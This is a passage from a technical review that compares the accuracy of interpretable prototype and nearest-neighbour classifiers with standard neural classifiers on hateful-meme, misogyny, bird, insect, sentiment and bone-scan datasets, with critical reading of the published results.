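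So the neural head is a fairly weak black box, partly because its encoders are frozen. With BERT alone, it reached 55.8% on Hateful Memes, while Kiela and colleagues got 62.8% from a fine-tuned BERT classifier. Stronger systems already existed. *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches* (Velioglu and Rose, 2020) reports 76.5% on the separate test set of the Hateful Memes competition, using an ensemble of networks that process picture and text jointly. The ensemble came third. Black boxes have since passed 80% on Hateful Memes.

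One MAMI team scored 77.8% with a simple head, a logistic regression on CLIP features, which is 7.7 points above the neural head. The team had an unusual advantage because it rated some of the test memes by hand and added them to its training data. Still, a better head on the same frozen encoders might well have beaten xDNN by more than 5 points. xDNN trails the best MAMI team by 18.6 points, but that gap also includes the effects of other encoders, fine-tuning and combining several models.

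### Why xDNN scored lower

Thakur and colleagues attribute the loss to xDNN's complete reliance on the pretrained features, whereas a neural head can learn complex patterns from them. This is plausible, and the formula for similarity suggests how it happens. When the embedding consists of a picture part and a text part laid end to end, the squared distance between a new meme and a prototype is a sum:

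$$\lVert x-p \rVert^2 = \lVert x_{\text{image}}-p_{\text{image}} \rVert^2 + \lVert x_{\text{text}}-p_{\text{text}} \rVert^2$$

Every number in the embedding contributes to the sum, whether or not it is related to hate. The sum has no term for a pairing such as a skunk together with "you". Hate-CLIPper can capture such pairings by multiplying embeddings, and a neural head can learn them.

Hateful Memes is an especially hard test for a method like this. The skunk meme and the harmless version with a rose have the same caption, so the text term is zero. If the skunk meme is in the test set and the rose meme is in the training set, the rose meme may well be the closest match, and it has the wrong label. The two are identical to a text encoder alone, which may be why xDNN scored 49.6% with BERT and 47.0% with BERTweet, slightly worse than guessing.

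The benefit from the second modality fits the same explanation. Adding BERTweet to CLIP raised the neural head's score by 1.6 points on both misogyny detection and Hateful Memes, while xDNN gained 0.6 and 0.2 points respectively. For classifying types of misogyny, the extra modality made little difference to either classifier.

MAMI also contains harmless memes that resemble misogynous ones. At least three quarters of the competing teams wrongly flagged the same 109 harmless memes. Fersini and colleagues found that 38% of those memes contained words or phrases such as "kitchen" or "dishwasher", which are common in misogynous memes. Seven of them looked like typical misogynous memes but had an extra element that reversed the message. Trained networks also misclassified these memes, so the problem is not specific to prototypes. However, xDNN cannot learn to give features such as a kitchen less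 weight.

xDNN showed no such loss on the images it was designed for. Angelov and Soares report 99.59% accuracy on road scenes sorted by conditions such as night, snow or tunnel, against 99.51% for VGG-16, the image network that also supplied xDNN's features. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, xDNN scored 75.4%, against 75.1% for the best neural network they list. Photographs of snowy roads belong to the same class because they look alike, but memes that look alike can differ only in whom the caption insults.

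Frozen encoders may also have put xDNN at a particular disadvantage. Angelov, Kangin and Zhang (2023) write in *Towards interpretable-by-design deep learning algorithms* that xDNN requires end-to-end training and fine-tuning. This is hard to reconcile with the original xDNN paper, in which xDNN takes its features from an existing pretrained network and trains on the road scenes in about four seconds.

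### Every meme became a prototype

xDNN turned every training meme into a prototype on both datasets, which surprised Thakur and colleagues. For MAMI, this means 5,000 prototypes per class. The same method had produced 63 prototypes in total from lung scans of people with and without COVID-19.

In the preprint, Thakur and colleagues suggest that memes within a class may differ too much from one another to share prototypes, and say they were still investigating. The workshop paper repeats the remark about variety but doesn't settle the question. Variety alone doesn't explain the outcome under the published rule, because a meme whose density is neither a new high nor a new low should join an existing prototype. It is hard to see how each of 5,000 memes in turn could set a new high or low. Thakur and colleagues reused publicly available code, which may apply a somewhat different rule.

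The tested system gave each new meme the label of the single most similar training meme, rather than summarising each class by a few representative cases. The measured gap is therefore the performance lost by copying one neighbour's label on frozen embeddings. It is weak evidence about prototype classifiers that train their prototypes together with the rest of the network. A reader could also hardly review all 5,000 training memes whose labels the system might copy.

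### Disputed labels

The annotators often disagreed when labelling MAMI. Fersini and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for complete agreement. It was 0.58 for whether a meme is misogynous and 0.34 for the type of misogyny. If half the labels are "misogynous", a kappa of 0.58 means two annotators agree on about 79% of memes. For Hateful Memes, Kiela and colleagues report 0.68 on a related measure, and an expert also checked the whole test set.

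MAMI's annotators marked certain memes about men in kitchens as free of stereotypes, but the organisers who released the labels thought some of these could count as benevolent sexism, which praises women for traditional roles. The organisers kept the labels because they believed they reflected the majority view. Thakur and colleagues conclude that labels for a subjective task like this are always open to question.

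Debatable labels lower the scores of both systems, but they may hurt xDNN more. A neural head learns from thousands of memes at once, so a few wrong labels have little effect on it. A system that copies the label of one neighbour also copies any error in that label. If 5% of all labels were wrong at random, and each system would otherwise be right about 70% of memes, the head would score 68.0% on the mislabelled test set, assuming the errors didn't affect its training. The copying system would also be affected by errors in the training labels and would score 66.2%. In this hypothetical case, wrong labels create a 1.8-point gap between otherwise equal systems. They could explain part of the 5-point gap in the study, but probably not all of it. A vote among several neighbours would reduce the effect of such errors.

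### What the retrieved memes showed

Thakur and colleagues built an interface that displays a system's prediction next to the closest training memes, and they inspected the results themselves. Their main example is a misogynous meme of a woman in a kitchen. With both encoders, CLIP and BERTweet, the example-based system retrieved three memes that were also misogynous and based on stereotypes, two of them about women and kitchens. With only one encoder, it mostly retrieved memes that shared a broad topic, such as feminism, but had a somewhat different meaning.

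The BERTweet version labelled the kitchen meme correctly, but none of the memes it retrieved was about women in kitchens. Thakur and colleagues take this as a sign that a model can be right for the wrong reasons. They may be right, but post-hoc examples cannot show whether the classification head relied on something irrelevant or used the kitchen remark while the similarity search returned poor examples.

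xDNN leaves no such doubt about which meme decided the label. With BERTweet, the closest prototype was a harmless meme that seemed unrelated to the kitchen meme. Since xDNN copies the label of the closest prototype, this match would also have made the prediction wrong, and a moderator could have noticed the mistake by looking at the explanation. With CLIP, alone or combined with BERTweet, the closest prototype was a misogynous cartoon. It bore little visual resemblance to the kitchen meme, but it also expressed a stereotype. Why the encoder placed the two close together remains hidden.

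Thakur and colleagues found the memes from the example-based system more relevant and more intuitive than xDNN's prototypes. This is their own judgement, illustrated with a single meme, and they did not test whether either kind of explanation helped moderators make better decisions. The example-based system compares memes by the 128 numbers from the last hidden layer, which is trained to separate the labels, so the memes it retrieves tend to share a label. xDNN compares the untrained embeddings instead. Running xDNN on the 128 trained numbers might improve both its prototypes and its accuracy, but the study has no results for that combination.

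## Is a nearest-neighbour vote less accurate than a standard classifier?

xDNN copied the label of a single training meme, and it compared memes by embeddings that nobody had trained for the task. A nearest-neighbour classifier can let several training memes vote, and recent systems also train the embeddings to make that vote reliable. With both changes, the vote comes within half a point of a standard head on memes like those in the training data. On memes from another source it does better than the standard head, though part of that lead comes from extra information.

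### How the vote works

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its labelled training cases. It turns a new case into an embedding, finds the $K$ stored cases with the most similar embeddings, and predicts a label from their labels. Multimodal systems usually compare cases after fusion, when each case, such as a meme, is represented by a single list of numbers.

Mei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection*, give closer neighbours more say. Their system, RA-HMD, computes

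$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar{y}_k \, s_k\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $s_k$ is the cosine similarity between the new meme and its $k$-th neighbour, and $\bar{y}_k$ is +1 if that neighbour is hateful and −1 if it is harmless. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose a meme has five neighbours. Three are hateful, with similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and two are harmless, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.6. Subtracting the harmless total from the hateful total gives 2.2 − 1.3 = 0.9, and $\sigma(0.9)$ is about 0.71, so the prediction is "hateful". The prediction can also differ from the majority label. If two hateful neighbours have similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 and three harmless ones have 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, the prediction is still "hateful", because 1.7 is greater than 1.2.

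The 0.71 is not a true probability, because the total behind it grows with the number of neighbours. Five hateful neighbours at 0.9 give 0.989 and twenty give a value indistinguishable from 1, although the neighbours agree equally well in both cases. Only the ranking of memes and which side of 0.5 each one falls on are meaningful.

RA-HMD uses 20 neighbours because its performance rose with $K$ and levelled off at about that number. This is one reason to expect it to perform better than xDNN, which used one neighbour.

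### Training the embeddings for the vote

Almost nothing in the vote itself is learned, so its accuracy depends on which memes the embedding places close together. If the embedding places the skunk meme next to its harmless version with a rose, no way of counting votes will help.

Mei and colleagues found this problem in Hate-CLIPper in 2023. They illustrated it with three hateful memes and two harmless variants of each, one with a different picture and one with a different caption. In Hate-CLIPper's embeddings, the similarity between a hateful meme and its variants ranged from 0.70 to 0.91. Their remedy was retrieval-guided contrastive learning (RGCL).

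RGCL keeps the CLIP encoders frozen and multiplies the picture and caption embeddings element by element, as Hate-CLIPper's less compute-intensive variant does. A small trainable network then turns the products into the embedding used for the comparison. The similarity can therefore depend on how a picture and its caption combine, which is impossible in xDNN because it adds separate picture and text distances.

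During training, the system looks up two memes for each training meme: the most similar one with the same label and the most similar one with the opposite label. The second is often a near-copy, like the rose version of the skunk meme. Training then reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s^+}}{e^{s^+} + \sum e^{s^-}}$$

where $s^+$ is the similarity to the meme with the same label and each $s^-$ is the similarity to a meme with the opposite label. Besides the near-copy, the sum includes whatever opposite-label memes happen to be in the same training batch. With a single opposite-label meme, $s^+ = 0.6$ and $s^- = 0.8$ give a loss of 0.80. If training moves the similarities to 0.9 and −0.5, the loss falls to 0.22. The first meme has moved closer and the second has moved away. Because the embeddings keep changing, RGCL rebuilds its store after every pass through the training data.

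After this training, the similarities between the three hateful memes and their variants ranged from −0.57 to −1.00, though these examples were hand-picked. Mei and colleagues also selected 24 confusable memes like these from the validation set, and accuracy on them rose from 66.7% to 83.3%, or 20 correct instead of 16.

RA-HMD applies the same idea to a large multimodal model, a general-purpose model that takes images and text as input and outputs text. It first fine-tunes the large model on labelled memes, together with a small network that converts the model's last internal state into an embedding. It then freezes the large model and trains only the small network and a logistic head (a linear head that outputs a probability), using both a contrastive loss like RGCL's and the ordinary classification loss.

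### Memes like the training data

Both papers compare the vote with a logistic head on the same trained embeddings, so the two methods differ only in the last step. The table gives accuracy when the training, stored and test memes all come from the same dataset.

| Embeddings | Test data | Logistic head | Neighbour vote | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-CLIPper | Hateful Memes | 76.0% | 73.3% | 2.7 points |
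| Hate-CLIPper with RGCL | Hateful Memes | 78.8% | 78.3% | 0.5 points |
| RA-HMD | Hateful Memes | 82.1% | 81.8% | 0.3 points |
| RA-HMD | HarMeme | 88.1% | 88.0% | 0.1 points |

The gaps in AUC are 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0 points. The RA-HMD figures are for its seven-billion-parameter version, which is built on Qwen2-VL-7B.

A gap of 0.5 points on Hateful Memes is five memes out of 1,000. The scores are averages over three training runs for RGCL and five for RA-HMD, and the accuracy of RGCL's logistic head had a standard deviation of 0.25 points across runs. Differences this small could be noise, but the vote never scores higher than the standard classifier in the table, so a small real loss is quite possible.

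The first two rows are the most informative because they differ only in contrastive training. With Hate-CLIPper's own training, which already adapts the embeddings to the labels, the vote scores 2.7 points lower than the logistic head. Contrastive training removes most of that gap and also improves the logistic head. On the same dataset, xDNN, which used one neighbour and untrained embeddings, scored 5.5 points lower than its neural head. The systems differ in other ways, but the pattern suggests that much of xDNN's loss came from its embeddings and its use of a single neighbour rather than from deciding by example itself.

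The baseline is also strong. A logistic head is simple, but here it uses the output of layers trained for the task. With RA-HMD's embeddings, it was the most accurate system in the comparison on Hateful Memes, ahead of a much larger model with 55 billion weights.

### Wrapper boxes: similar results on text

Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, tried the same substitution without any special training for the vote. They fine-tuned three language models in the usual way, removed the head and ran a simple classifier on the embeddings from the layer below it. They call the result a wrapper box. They tried an unweighted vote among five neighbours, a decision tree, and a method that sorts the training cases into one cluster per label and gives a new case the label of the nearest cluster centre.

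One task was to recognise toxic statements, with 6,980 training examples. The other was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with about 549,000 training pairs. The table shows the accuracy gap in points. A negative gap means the wrapper box was more accurate than the original network.

| Classifier on top | Toxic statements: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 | Sentence pairs: BART | DeBERTa | Flan-T5 |
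|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five neighbours | −0.7 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Decision tree | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Cluster centres | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

None of the six accuracy differences for the neighbour vote is statistically significant, though the 0.8-point loss comes close (p = 0.054). Su and colleagues ran each experiment once and used a test that treats the two classifiers' predictions as if they came from separate samples. A paired test such as McNemar's would have been better at detecting small differences.

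The vote also made a different mix of mistakes, which accuracy doesn't show. With DeBERTa, it was one percentage point more accurate on toxic statements than the original network, but it caught only 68.3% of them, compared with the network's 73.9%. Its accuracy was still higher because it raised fewer false alarms. For a moderator who cares most about missed cases, the vote would be worse.

This evidence comes from text alone. It supports the idea that a fine-tuned network has mostly separated the classes before its last layer, so that many simple classifiers can then assign the labels. It doesn't show whether the same holds after fusion, where the harmless variants in Hateful Memes make classification harder.

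### Memes from another source

Standard meme classifiers do badly outside the dataset they were trained on. In *Text or Image?*, Aggarwal, Mehrabanian and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three multimodal classifiers on each of three meme datasets and tested each resulting model on all three datasets. Macro F1 averaged 0.76 on the dataset used for training and 0.47 on the other two. Most of the performance that carried over came from the captions, and text-only classifiers did about as well as the multimodal ones on unfamiliar memes.

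A neighbour vote might do better on a new dataset, since it doesn't depend on a fixed boundary between the classes. The two Mei papers again compare it with a logistic head on the same embeddings, this time with the system trained on one dataset and tested on another. Each cell gives accuracy, then AUC, both in percent.

| System | Trained on | Tested on | Memes in the store | Logistic head | Neighbour vote |
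|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGCL | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | 50.9 / 59.4 | 57.2 / 60.0 |
| RGCL | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | Hateful Memes | 50.9 / 59.4 | 59.9 / 66.6 |
| RA-HMD | HarMeme | Hateful Memes | Hateful Memes | 55.4 / 59.5 | 69.3 / 77.1 |
| RA-HMD | Hateful Memes | HarMeme | HarMeme | 52.2 / 57.9 | 81.7 / 88.8 |

The vote scores higher in every comparison, but the two classifiers have the same information only in the first row. In that row, the vote leads by 6.3 points in accuracy but only 0.6 in AUC. The two rank the memes about equally well, so most of the accuracy lead probably comes from the logistic head's threshold, which suited COVID-19 memes but not the new ones. Moving the threshold might have removed much of the difference. Neither classifier is good, since guessing would score 50%.

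In the other rows, the store holds labelled training memes from the same dataset as the test memes, 8,500 for Hateful Memes and about 3,000 for HarMeme. The logistic head wasn't trained on these, so the vote's 29.5-point lead on HarMeme isn't an accuracy gap in the usual sense. The logistic head scores 52.2% there, less than the 65% a program would score by labelling every meme harmless. A fair comparison would use a logistic head refitted to the same labelled memes with the rest of the network frozen. Refitting takes little computing power, but this comparison doesn't include a refitted head.

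Mei and colleagues also ran the vote on the original Qwen2-VL-7B, before any training on memes, which gives some idea of how much the labelled memes contribute. The vote reached 72.4% on HarMeme, 20 points above RA-HMD's logistic head, which had been through all the training but had no examples from HarMeme. RA-HMD's training on a different meme dataset added another 9.3 points to the vote on HarMeme and raised it from 64.5% to 69.3% on Hateful Memes. So the labelled memes account for much of the advantage, and better embeddings for a good part of the rest.

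The RA-HMD paper reports the vote's results on unfamiliar data for all six of its datasets, but in these tests it compares the vote with ordinary fine-tuned models, not with the logistic head. The ordinary model in the next table is Qwen2-VL-7B, fine-tuned on the same source data. It was tested with no examples in its prompt and with four labelled examples, and the table shows the better result. The last column shows the result for RA-HMD's logistic head when it is trained only on the dataset being tested.

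| Test data (accuracy) | Ordinary model, unfamiliar data | RA-HMD vote, unfamiliar data | RA-HMD logistic head, trained on this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | 64.1% | 69.3% | 82.1% |
| HarMeme (COVID-19) | 62.4% | 81.7% | 88.1% |
| MAMI (misogyny) | 66.0% | 75.6% | 79.9% |
| Harm-P (US politics) | 56.4% | 64.5% | 91.6% |
| MultiOFF (offensive memes) | 63.1% | 63.8% | 71.1% |
| PrideMM (LGBTQ+ topics) | 64.5% | 69.3% | 78.1% |

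The vote's lead over the ordinary model ranges from 0.7 points on MultiOFF (one meme out of 149) to 19.3 points on HarMeme. This comparison is also uneven, because the ordinary model gets four examples in its prompt while the vote can search a store of hundreds or thousands. But the vote makes practical use of a large store, and Mei and colleagues found that putting more examples in the prompt did not reliably help.

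The last column gives results with a store of relevant memes but no training on them. The vote falls 4.3 points short on MAMI and 27.1 points short on Harm-P, so adding new examples to the store doesn't replace retraining if accuracy on the new kind of meme matters most.

### Changing the store instead of the model

New examples do take effect quickly. When a new hateful joke starts to spread, moderators can label a few instances and add them to the store, and the next prediction will take them into account. They can remove a mislabelled meme just as quickly. Mei and colleagues also suggest using one trained network with separate stores for communities that have different ideas of what is offensive.

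In the clearest measurement, Mei and colleagues attacked RA-HMD by scattering black and white pixels over the Hateful Memes test images, which people could still recognise. The logistic head's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.5%, and the vote's fell from 81.8% to 76.6%. Adding images with the same kind of noise to the store raised the vote's accuracy to 78.4% without retraining. The interpretable classifier had been 0.3 points behind on clean memes and was now 2.9 points ahead on noisy ones. Retraining the logistic head on noisy images might have closed that gap, but the store is meant to make retraining unnecessary.

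Updating the stored examples helps only if the embedding already places new memes near others of the same class. Giving Hate-CLIPper, trained on HarMeme without RGCL, a store of Hateful Memes examples lowered its accuracy on Hateful Memes from 51.9% to 50.3%. When the model was trained with RGCL, the same change raised accuracy from 57.2% to 59.9%.

### What a neighbour tells the reader

These neighbours produce the label, so a moderator can recalculate the vote and spot a mislabelled neighbour. Thakur and colleagues' example-based system, by contrast, retrieved its memes after the label had been produced. The similarities are still opaque, as they were with xDNN.

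In one test pair from Su and colleagues, the first sentence describes two women embracing while they hold takeaway packages, and the second states that two women are holding packages. The nearest training pair they retrieved is about boys showing off their blue tongues. In both pairs, the second sentence follows from the first because it repeats part of it. Su and colleagues think that neighbours like this often call for the same reasoning as the new case, but the network may have put the two pairs together merely because it had learned to group everything labelled "follows".

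Training for the vote could make this ambiguity worse. RGCL trains the embeddings of memes with the same label to be close together, and in its illustrations, memes with opposite labels ended up almost as far apart as cosine similarity allows. If all hateful memes end up in nearly the same place, "similar" means little more than "also hateful", and showing the neighbours repeats the verdict without explaining it. The wrapper box results also support this concern. Replacing the whole training set with two or three cluster centres lowered scores by at most 2.8 points, so most of the information about the label must already be in the position of the embedding. RGCL pulls each meme closer to the most similar meme with the same label, which should preserve some resemblance in content, but neither Mei paper measures whether it does.

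Twenty neighbours are also a lot to read. A system could show only the closest two or three, but then the explanation would be incomplete and sometimes misleading. In the five-neighbour example above, the top two are both hateful, so a moderator who saw only those would not know that the next two had a different label. In a real case from Su and colleagues, the vote classified a statement against government services for people who "cannot help themselves" as benign, although the closest training statement was labelled "harmful". Using five neighbours and showing all of them avoids the problem, and on their data the choice of $K$ between 1 and 9 made little difference. For RA-HMD, cutting 20 neighbours to five would probably lower accuracy somewhat. If the training cases are private, such as patients' scans, a hospital may be unable to show any of them.

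A decision also may not depend on the particular neighbours displayed with it. Su and colleagues removed the nearest training examples that supported a prediction, one by one, until the vote changed. This took a median of 211 removals for toxic statements and about 78 for sentence pairs. When one neighbour is removed, the next nearest takes its place and usually has the same label, so the decision may stand even if someone gets all five neighbours removed from the store. The removed examples also keep some influence, because the network learned its embeddings from them and deleting them from the store doesn't undo that training. Correcting labels has a more direct effect. If all five neighbours had the wrong label, they would still be the nearest after the correction, and in a vote between two labels they would now reverse the decision.

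## Do classifiers built on learned prototypes match standard ones?

A nearest-neighbour vote can draw on any of thousands of training cases, too many for anyone to review in advance. A prototype classifier instead compares each new case with a much smaller set of representative cases, which it learns together with the embeddings. ProtoPNet, the design that most later systems build on, has scored from 3.5 points below to 2.9 points above a standard classifier with the same image encoder. Multimodal versions have mostly matched or beaten the black-box classifiers they were compared with, although some of those were weak.

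### How ProtoPNet recognises a bird

*This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Rudin's group, introduced the prototypical part network (ProtoPNet) and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

The encoder divides a photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and gives each patch its own embedding of 128 to 512 numbers. The classifier holds ten prototypes per species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of numbers as long as a patch embedding. For every prototype $p$, the classifier finds the closest patch $z$ in the photograph and turns the distance into a similarity:

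$$s(p) = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\lVert z-p \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p \rVert^2 + \varepsilon}$$

The tiny number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. Squared distances of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6, respectively.

The last layer multiplies the similarities by weights and adds them up for each species, and the classifier picks the species with the highest total. For a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the bird's head matched a prototypical woodpecker head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a prototypical wing with 4.392. A reader can recompute the woodpecker's total from these and the other weighted similarities.

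Training has three stages and needs no labels for parts such as heads and wings. The first stage adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for those of other species. The training objective penalises wrong labels. It also encourages each photograph to have at least one patch close to a prototype of its own species and all its patches far from the prototypes of other species.

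After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any real bird. The second stage, projection, therefore replaces each prototype with the nearest patch embedding from a training photograph of the same species. Each prototype then corresponds to a piece of a real photograph, which the system can show to a user. The third stage adjusts only the last layer, pushing its negative weights towards zero so that the classifier rarely classifies a bird as a sparrow on the grounds that it doesn't look like a gull.

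Projection is where interpretability threatens accuracy most directly, since it overwrites the values that training had found best. Chen and colleagues prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species has a large enough lead. With $m$ prototypes per species, the required lead is

$$2m \log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

where $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, helps set how far the prototypes may move. The product inside the logarithm is always greater than 2, so with ten prototypes per species the lead must exceed 13.9. The woodpecker's head and wing together contribute only 10.9. The theorem protects clear cases, then, and promises nothing about close ones, so the cost has to be measured.

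### Better on weak encoders, worse on strong ones

Chen and colleagues trained six encoders with and without prototypes on the same cropped photographs, which makes the comparison fair.

| Encoder | Standard | ProtoPNet | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | −1.5 points |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | −2.9 points |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | 3.1 points |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | 3.5 points |
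| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | 0.3 points |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | 2.1 points |

The average gap is 0.8 points, but prototypes improved performance for the two encoders with the weakest standard classifiers and reduced it for the other four. A developer who can choose any of the six encoders would compare the best standard network with the best ProtoPNet, a gap of 2.1 points.

Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of B-CNN, a strong black box of the time. The combined model still classifies by adding up prototype scores, but it uses 6,000 prototypes. Chen and colleagues describe its accuracy as on par with some of the best networks, but a more natural comparison would be with three combined black boxes. On uncropped photographs, a combination of three ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, against 84.1% for B-CNN. The highest score in their comparison,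 86.5%, came from MA-CNN, a partly interpretable network that highlights the parts of a photograph it relies on but doesn't match them to known cases.

Some prototypes are wasted because they tend to converge on the same feature, as Lin (2026) observes in *Diverse by Design*. Lin prevents this by tying each prototype to its own attention head, a component that selects which parts of the image to use. The resulting network scored 81.69% on the same collection of bird images.

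Even without duplicates, 2,000 prototypes are hard to take in. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) arranges prototypes in a decision tree, called ProtoTree. At each fork, the classifier goes right if the photograph contains something like a particular prototype and left if it doesn't. The tree needed about a tenth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet and was more accurate on birds and cars. Five trees together were nearly as accurate as the best black boxes, which led ProtoTree's developers to question whether interpretable designs have to lose accuracy. The trees did much worse in a later test on insects.

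### Photographs and DNA

Bahng, Donnelly and colleagues (2025), in *What You See is (Usually) What You Get*, extended both designs to two modalities. Their data cover 41,660 insects from 516 species, each with a photograph and a DNA sequence. Some species are rare, so they report balanced accuracy. Before combining the modalities, they compared prototypes with standard classifiers on each one:

| Input and encoder | Standard | ProtoPNet | Gap | ProtoTree | Gap |
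|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, VGG-16 | 70.1% | 72.4% | −2.3 points | – | – |
| Photographs, ResNet-50 | 78.3% | 79.1% | −0.7 points | – | – |
| Photographs, DenseNet-161 | 84.0% | 80.5% | 3.5 points | – | – |
| Photographs, ProtoTree | 78.3% (ResNet-50) | – | – | 67.6% | 10.7 points |
| DNA, small network | 98.6% | 98.2% | 0.5 points | 87.5% | 11.1 points |

As with the birds, ProtoPNet outperforms the standard classifier when both use the weakest encoder but does worse when both use the strongest. The best standard classifier for photographs again beats the best ProtoPNet.

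The trees lose about 11 points on both kinds of input. During training, an insect goes partly down both branches at each fork, in proportion to its similarity to the prototype. One likely reason for the loss is that in use it follows a single path, so one wrong branch can rule out the correct species. ProtoPNet can outweigh one bad match with several good ones. The insect trees also had only 1,023 prototypes for 516 species, about two per species, while the image ProtoPNets had at least ten per species.

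Bahng and colleagues had a practical reason for combining the two modalities. A DNA test is expensive, and researchers often have to capture or kill the animal to get a sample. Their main system therefore tries to work out whether the test could change the answer before anyone runs it. It gives each species $j$ a weighted average of two ProtoPNet scores:

$$\text{score}_j = w_j \cdot \text{image}_j + (1-w_j) \cdot \text{DNA}_j$$

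An extra layer on the image network predicts the DNA scores from the photograph alone. The system then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to set a margin for future ones. It compares predicted and real DNA scores on insects that were set aside, and finds a margin for each species wide enough to cover, say, 95% of the errors. For a new insect, it gives the leading species the lowest plausible DNA score within its margin and every rival the highest. If the leading species still ranks first, the DNA test is unnecessary.

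Suppose the image weight is 0.6 and the margin is 3 for every species. Species A leads with an image score of 10 and a predicted DNA score of 12, so its worst case is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 9 = 9.6. Species B has an image score of 5 and a predicted DNA score of 4, so its best case is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8. The system skips the DNA test because A's worst case is higher than B's best case. If B's scores were 9 and 8, its best case would be 9.8, and the system would require the test.

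At the 95% setting, the system skipped the DNA test for 40.26% of the insects and reached 97.32%, compared with 97.57% when it used DNA for every insect. The 95% applies to each species' score separately, not to all 516 at once, so it is not a strict guarantee about the final label. Still, at nearly every setting the system wrongly skipped a test less often than the nominal rate. A version with a strict joint guarantee was about 12 points less accurate than the DNA-only ProtoPNet. The tree version mixes photograph and DNA prototypes in one tree. An insect whose path meets only photograph prototypes needs no DNA test. This version skipped 76.15% of the tests, but its balanced accuracy was only 82.60%.

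Bahng and colleagues conclude that their methods "match the strong performance of multimodal black box models". Their results table doesn't support this, because every black box in it uses only photographs or only DNA. They report results for CLIBD, which was trained to place photographs and DNA in a shared embedding space, with only one input at a time. The most accurate black box, the small DNA network, scores 98.64%, 1.1 percentage points higher than the prototype system with both modalities. The DNA-only ProtoPNet is also more accurate than the combined system, so adding photographs slightly lowered accuracy.

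The system's main benefit is that it avoids two in five DNA tests while staying within 1.3 points of the DNA-only black box. Bahng and colleagues point out that their rule for skipping tests works with any pair of single-modality models, so the saving doesn't depend on interpretability. Two black boxes could use the rule too, and the DenseNet black box classifies photographs better than any of the ProtoPNets, but Bahng and colleagues don't test such a pair.

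### Prototypes for a combination of modalities

In the insect system, a prototype is a piece of a photograph or a piece of DNA. *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks* (Narayanan and Bergen, 2026) uses a similar design for climate and satellite data. Each channel, such as a map of one physical variable, has its own prototypes, and those for the same class can come from different training examples. Narayanan and Bergen report performance comparable to that of standard networks. Scientists can see from the separate prototypes which variable mattered, but the similarities to each prototype are only added together, so no prototype can represent a combination such as an image of a skunk with the word "you".

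*Multimodal prototypical network for interpretable sentiment classification* (Song, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses both kinds. Its system, MMPNet, classifies the opinion a speaker expresses in a video clip as positive or negative. It compares short stretches of the words, the voice and the images with separate sets of prototypes, applying ProtoPNet's similarity formula to segments of time instead of patches of a photograph. Another set of prototypes covers all three modalities joined together.

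| Accuracy | CMU-MOSI (686 test clips) | CMU-MOSEI (4,659 test clips) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders with a standard head | 71.9% | 71.5% |
| MulT, best black box listed | 72.2% | 71.8% |
| MMPNet, separate prototypes only | 73.0% | 72.1% |
| MMPNet, joint prototypes only | 73.4% | 72.6% |
| MMPNet, both | 75.1% | 73.4% |

MMPNet beats MulT by 2.9 and 1.6 points. It beats the most similar black box, which also has one encoder per modality but joins them under an ordinary head, by 3.2 and 1.9 points. Using the joint prototypes alongside the separate ones adds 2.1 and 1.3 points, which fits the idea that some opinions show only in words and delivery together.

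The baselines are dated, though. MulT is from 2019, and all the models used GloVe, a 2014 set of word vectors that gives a word the same embedding in every sentence. The comparison is fair because the models shared this limitation. But prototypes did best on the weakest encoders with both birds and insects, so the lead here might shrink or disappear with embeddings from a modern language model.

MMPNet also explains less than ProtoPNet, which shows users both the part of an input that influenced the label and the learned prototype it resembles. MMPNet can show which seconds of a clip influenced the label, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot visualise the prototypes those seconds resemble.

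### A vote among representative patients

Prototypes can also be whole cases. *ProtoMedX* (Lopez Pellicer, Mariucci and colleagues, 2025) classifies patients' bones as normal, osteopenic (somewhat thin) or osteoporotic. It combines a scan of the lower spine with eleven facts from the patient's record, such as age, weight and previous fractures. The data come from 4,160 patients of Britain's National Health Service.

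ProtoMedX processes the scan with a frozen encoder and the patient's record with a small trained network. It then fuses the two outputs and compares the result with 18 prototypes, six for each diagnosis. As in ProtoPNet, training regularly moves each prototype onto the nearest real training case, which here is a patient. The diagnosis is decided by a vote among the three nearest prototypes, with closer ones counting for more. A doctor can look up the patients behind those prototypes and compare their records with the new patient's.

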